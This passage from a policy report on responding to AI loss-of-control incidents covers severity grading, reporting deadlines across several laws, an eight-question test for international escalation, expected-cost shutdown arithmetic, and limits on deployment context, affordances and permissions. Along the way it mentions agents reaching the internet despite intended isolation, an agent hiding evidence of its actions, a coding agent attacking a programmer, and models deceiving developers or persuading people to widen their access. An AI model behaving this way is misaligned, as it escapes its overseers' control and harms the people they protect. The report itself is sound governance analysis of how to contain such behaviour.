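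The national risk threshold of $1.4 billion would make a poor trigger for escalating the response, because a growing event can stay below it for weeks after people could have predicted that the event would exceed it. A better trigger is the first serious failure to stop the system. If an operator has used the controls it prepared and the AI system or its effects are still spreading, someone with wider powers should take over, even if the damage so far is small.

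RAND's proposals cover three stages:

- *Detection.* Governments and developers would agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for recognising it. They would share more information, including about who has large amounts of computing power.
- *Escalation.* Developers would write clear protocols and practise them. Governments would consider mandatory reporting, and would set up protected channels for employees who want to raise an alarm.
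- *Containment.* Developers would prepare measures that are quick and flexible. Researchers would look for better ones, since firewalls and malware detection may not hold an advanced system.

Later events have supported the escalation proposals most, since a practised protocol might have brought the early warnings at OpenAI to someone who could connect them. The containment proposals are the hardest to carry out. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk, so a good emergency plan can't make up for poor monitoring.

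A duty to report doesn't create the ability to respond. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an industry body, lists confusing the two as a common pitfall. A ministry could receive a perfect report within an hour and still have no engineers to send, no authority over the hosting firms and no list of whom to call. In a Bounded event, those gaps would do far more harm than a late report.

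### When the law requires a report

Most of the legal triggers depend on harm. Gomez and colleagues found that all four types of "serious incident" in the EU AI Act require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. California's SB 53 also mostly requires harm, except when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Must harm have occurred? |
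|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or infringement of fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the type of incident | Yes, with a partial exception for fundamental rights |
| EU Code of Practice | The same events, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the type of incident | Mostly, though a serious breach can be enough |
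| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, injury or death from loss of control or stolen model weights, or deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, except for deception |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | Mostly |
| OpenAI's framework of September 2026 | Incidents under the company's own rules | 6 or 12 business days, depending on the investigation needed | Gravity does not set the deadline |
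| NIST, NSA and CISA | Control incidents and near-misses | Voluntary | No |

Under California's SB 53, an event is a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if it destroys property worth more than $1 billion. That sum scores 61 on the Apollo scale, one point below the border between Deviation and Bounded. The Apollo scale has no separate threshold for casualties, but under SB 53 an AI system that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe even if it damaged no property. Gomez and colleagues note that such high thresholds leave out a lot, such as a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm.

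Waiting for harm works badly when one organisation can see a danger that another will suffer, though it makes sense for a rule about compensation. If a model's weights leave a developer's servers, the developer knows they are gone but may never learn what someone did with them. Gomez and colleagues therefore want developers to report some dangers before anyone has confirmed harm. The World Health Organization's rules similarly require a country to report a single case of smallpox, without waiting to see how many people fall ill.

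OpenAI's deadlines are unusual because they depend on how much investigation an incident needs rather than how serious it is. Complicated incidents do take longer to understand, and the Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. But the most serious incidents will often be the most complicated, so this rule could give them the longest delay. Sending a short notice with only the time, the systems involved and a phone number, then a full account later, would avoid most of this problem.

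The Medicare breach shows how much depends on what triggers a report. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August 2026 and told the Australian government on 10 September. Even the longer of OpenAI's current limits, twelve business days, would have required a warning by 28 August if counted from 12 August, almost two weeks earlier than the actual one. A rule like California's might not have required any report, because nobody is known to have been injured.

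The United States may soon have stricter general rules. A 2022 law would require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the final regulation was still under White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would set the same deadline for the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Both would cover security incidents, so they might not apply to an agent that made an unauthorised payment without breaking into anything.

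### When to involve other countries

An AI system can spread across borders faster than governments can arrange a meeting. Gomez and colleagues designed a test, assessed against the laws in force in April 2026, for deciding when an incident needs an international response. It asks eight questions in order:

1. *Cause.* Did an AI system help to cause the incident?
2. *Scope.* Does existing law exclude it, as it may for military systems?
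3. *Immediate escalation.* Did an AI help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights leak, or did the developer lose control? Any of these is enough, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm.
4. *Pattern.* Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? If so, officials assess them together.
5. *Harm.* Does the harm belong to a recognised category, and has it reached one of the top two levels on MIT's five-level scale?
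6. *Spread.* Does containment need several countries to cooperate?
7. *Permanence.* Will irreversible damage in one country affect others?
8. *Near miss.* Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The test puts each incident into one of three groups. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. The researchers tried it on ten cases.

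| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Thousands of people make sexualised images of others with Grok | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves a database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its code | Alert |
| An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard |
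| Israel's army reportedly uses AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a user who later attacks a school | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-written propaganda | Escalate |
| Websites linked to Russia plant propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |

The test worked well for sudden, serious events with a clear cause, but less well for loss of control. The coding agent, the case chosen to represent that risk, got only an alert, although under the third question any loss of control by a developer is supposed to be escalated. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on, so presumably nobody could establish that a developer had lost control. If that is the reason, an agent whose origin is hidden gets a milder response than one whose owner comes forward. Hugging Face was in a similar position in July, before OpenAI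 identified the agents as its own. An unknown operator should be a reason to escalate, at least until someone finds out who can switch the agent off.

Discarding two of the cases is easy to defend. Nobody had confirmed that AI played any part in the ricin plot, and in the school attack AI offered a chance to notice the danger that was missed, but didn't cause it. Discarding the military case is harder to defend. The researchers followed the exclusions in existing law and added none of their own, so the test ignores AI in one of the settings where losing control could do the most damage.

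Asking the pattern question kept the cases of sexualised images and psychological harm from being dismissed, since each image or conversation looked minor on its own. Neither case reached the top two levels in any one category, so the decision to escalate must have depended on the researchers' judgement of the total, which officials could judge differently.

Harms without a beginning or an end are harder to match to a response. OpenAI reported that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs linked to psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If that always triggered an international response, the response would never end, but if it never did, officials would miss a serious harm. Gomez and colleagues borrow a solution from banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. Governments would agree on categories of harm, measure the usual level of each, and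 respond to an abnormal rise.

The same method might help with passive loss of control, which otherwise never produces an event to grade. A ministry could track how many AI-drafted decisions no official has read and intervene when the number passes a limit. It should choose the limit early, because if it first measured its baseline after years of dependence, it would record dependence as normal.

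### When a shutdown pays

Some responses to a suspected Bounded event are disruptive, and responders have to choose before they know whether the danger is real. Saul (2026), who manages a team that responds to security incidents at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to prepare a decision tree in advance. It should record what they can isolate without breaking their own operations, and what harm doing nothing would cause.

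Suppose that a shutdown costs $20 million and would avert a loss of $1.4 billion. It pays in expectation if

chance of the loss > $20 million / $1.4 billion ≈ 1.4 percent.

If the chance of disaster is 5 percent, doing nothing has an expected cost of $70 million, so the shutdown is worth its cost. At half a percent, the expected cost is $7 million, and the shutdown is too expensive. If the shutdown would avert only half of the loss, the break-even chance doubles to about 2.9 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that responders don't need to think a disaster is likely before they act.

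A cheaper first step can lower the bar a long way. Imagine a one-day pause that costs $1 million, keeps the danger from growing and lets investigators find out for certain whether it is real. They shut the system down only if it is. With a 2 percent chance of disaster, the expected cost of each choice is:

- do nothing: 2 percent of $1.4 billion, or $28 million
- shut down at once: $20 million
- pause, then shut down if necessary: $1 million plus 2 percent of $20 million, or $1.4 million.

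The pause is worth making whenever the chance exceeds about 0.07 percent. In practice, though, a pause may be incomplete. At OpenAI, stopping one group of agents did not stop everything the group had started. An investigation may also find nothing because the agent hid the evidence.

The calculation also depends on who is doing it. If the operator would pay only $100 million of the $1.4 billion and the public would pay the rest, a shutdown makes financial sense for the operator only once the chance of disaster exceeds 20 percent. Between 1.4 and 20 percent, a shutdown is in the public's interest but not the operator's. This is the best reason to have someone else decide how to respond to a Bounded event, however competent the operator's engineers are.

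The calculation should also include false alarms. With a 2 percent chance of disaster, 49 out of 50 shutdowns will prove unnecessary. The 50 shutdowns cost $1 billion and avert one loss of $1.4 billion, for a net gain of $400 million. But customers leave, staff begin to doubt the alarms, and someone eventually disconnects them. If these effects added $10 million to the cost of each unnecessary shutdown, the chance of disaster needed to justify a shutdown would rise from 1.4 to about 2.1 percent.

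When incidents are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor is accurate. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises an article sponsored by a security company, mentions a laboratory that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. A monitor that caught all six and wrongly flagged one harmless run in 1,000 would raise about 141 false alarms, so only about 4 percent of its alarms would be real. Shutting down the whole laboratory for each alarm would be absurd, but pausing a single run would cause almost no disruption. Weak evidence should therefore lead to minor, reversible steps, with more disruptive ones reserved for stronger evidence.

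The chance of a large loss is the hardest number to estimate, and the loss so far is a poor guide to it. In an invented example, two events have each caused $10 million in losses. One has stopped growing, but losses from the other double every week, and two attempts to stop it have failed. Both score 47 on the Apollo scale, but the second would pass $1.4 billion after about seven more weeks. Responders should act on how fast an event is likely to grow and how hard it is to stop, and weigh that against all the consequences of being wrong. The damage already done matters mainly for compensation and the final grade.

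Responders can't decide every case by comparing financial costs. If switching off a hospital's AI system might kill patients, responders should separately compare those deaths with the deaths the shutdown would prevent.

### Prevention for Strict loss of control

No response is possible after a Strict loss of control, because by definition nobody can contain it. The shutdown formula also fails at this grade. With the $543.5 trillion that Stix and colleagues assign to human extinction, a $20 million shutdown would be worth its cost if the chance of extinction were above one in 27 million. Nobody can estimate a chance that small, so under the formula almost any rumour would justify switching off almost any system. The grade can still guide decisions made long before an event, about which systems to build and where to use them.

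Stix and colleagues recommend limiting three things that people can decide today. They think policymakers can't yet rely on the usual approach, which is to look for dangerous abilities in the AI system, because researchers disagree about which abilities could lead to loss of control, how they combine, and at what level they become dangerous.

A system's *deployment context* is its task and the place where it does it. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps the same army choose targets. Stix and colleagues say a malfunction is likely to have severe effects in critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. They advise organisations to examine how one failure could spread to connected systems, including ones without AI. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

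*Affordances* are the means by which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection or a tool for creating cloud accounts. The organisation should ask whether the task needs each one, and then list everything the system could do with it. An email tool meant for sending reminders also lets an agent persuade, threaten or hire people.

*Permissions* determine what a system is authorised to do with its affordances. An agent may be able to reach a social media site but have permission only to read posts, not to publish them. Stix and colleagues recommend granting the minimum permissions the task requires and considering how much oversight is given up with each new one.

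In practice, decisions about the setting, the agent's access and its permissions work together. Suppose a hospital wants an agent to plan nurses' shifts. The setting is sensitive, so the hospital first checks what would happen if the rota failed for a day. The agent needs access to staff records but not the internet, and it only needs permission to propose changes, not make them. If the agent malfunctions, a manager sees a strange rota and rejects it. The same limits would help with a Deviation or a Bounded event, so the hospital can set them without knowing which grade a failure would reach, which nobody can know in advance.

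An advantage of the advice is that it doesn't require predicting what AI will be capable of, but it does require knowing what access a system really has. OpenAI intended its agents to work without the internet, but they found a way to reach it. An organisation that writes "no internet access" on a form has recorded what the system is allowed to do, and it still has to test whether the system can get online. The US agencies' assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses is a useful correction to relying on stated permissions.

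Stix and colleagues acknowledge two longer-term difficulties. Because limits make AI less useful, companies and governments will have growing reasons to relax them. More advanced systems may also persuade people to grant extra access, or get around the limits in ways nobody foresees. Stix and colleagues suggest reviewing the limits at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. Requiring a written justification for each permission an agent gains would help, because access that grows one harmless step at a time is easy to overlook.

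### How grading fails in use

Even a well-designed scale does harm if people use it as a reason to delay the response. Officials may withhold a grade until they have a loss figure, but the 2026 incidents graded earlier still have none. The operator usually holds the information needed to calculate the loss, and it has little reason to provide it quickly if a higher grade brings stricter duties. Officials can avoid this delay by assigning a provisional grade based on a rough range of losses, or by treating a failed attempt to stop the system as enough to raise the grade.

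People also grade events by who was at fault. The US definition of a control incident encourages this by excluding agents that an attacker has tricked with hidden instructions. The agencies drew this distinction because a tricked agent and one that departs from its task unprompted need different repairs. But responders often can't tell the two apart during the event. The article that Lebanon24 summarises makes this objection, and notes that investigators start with an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their test for much the same reason.

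Fault can also distort a grade in the other direction. According to TechRadar, Anthropic mainly attributed its own incidents to faulty test software and operational mistakes. Even if that is accurate, an agent that broke into a company because someone misconfigured a test did the same damage as one that broke in by itself. Responders should grade what happened and how hard it was to stop, and investigate blame separately, because otherwise every company has an incentive to describe its worst incident as simple human error.

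The last failure is to leave the first grade in place. Early grades rest on poor information, and an organisation that has announced "Deviation" may find it embarrassing to announce something worse. A review date helps, but some events should prompt a new grade immediately: another victim, a failed repair, a copy of the system in an unexpected place, or losses that have doubled since the last report. Officials should also be able to lower the grade once containment holds. Knowing this will make them less afraid to raise it while they are unsure. The first review should take place well within 90 days, before ordinary access logs disappear along with the evidence that could change the grade.
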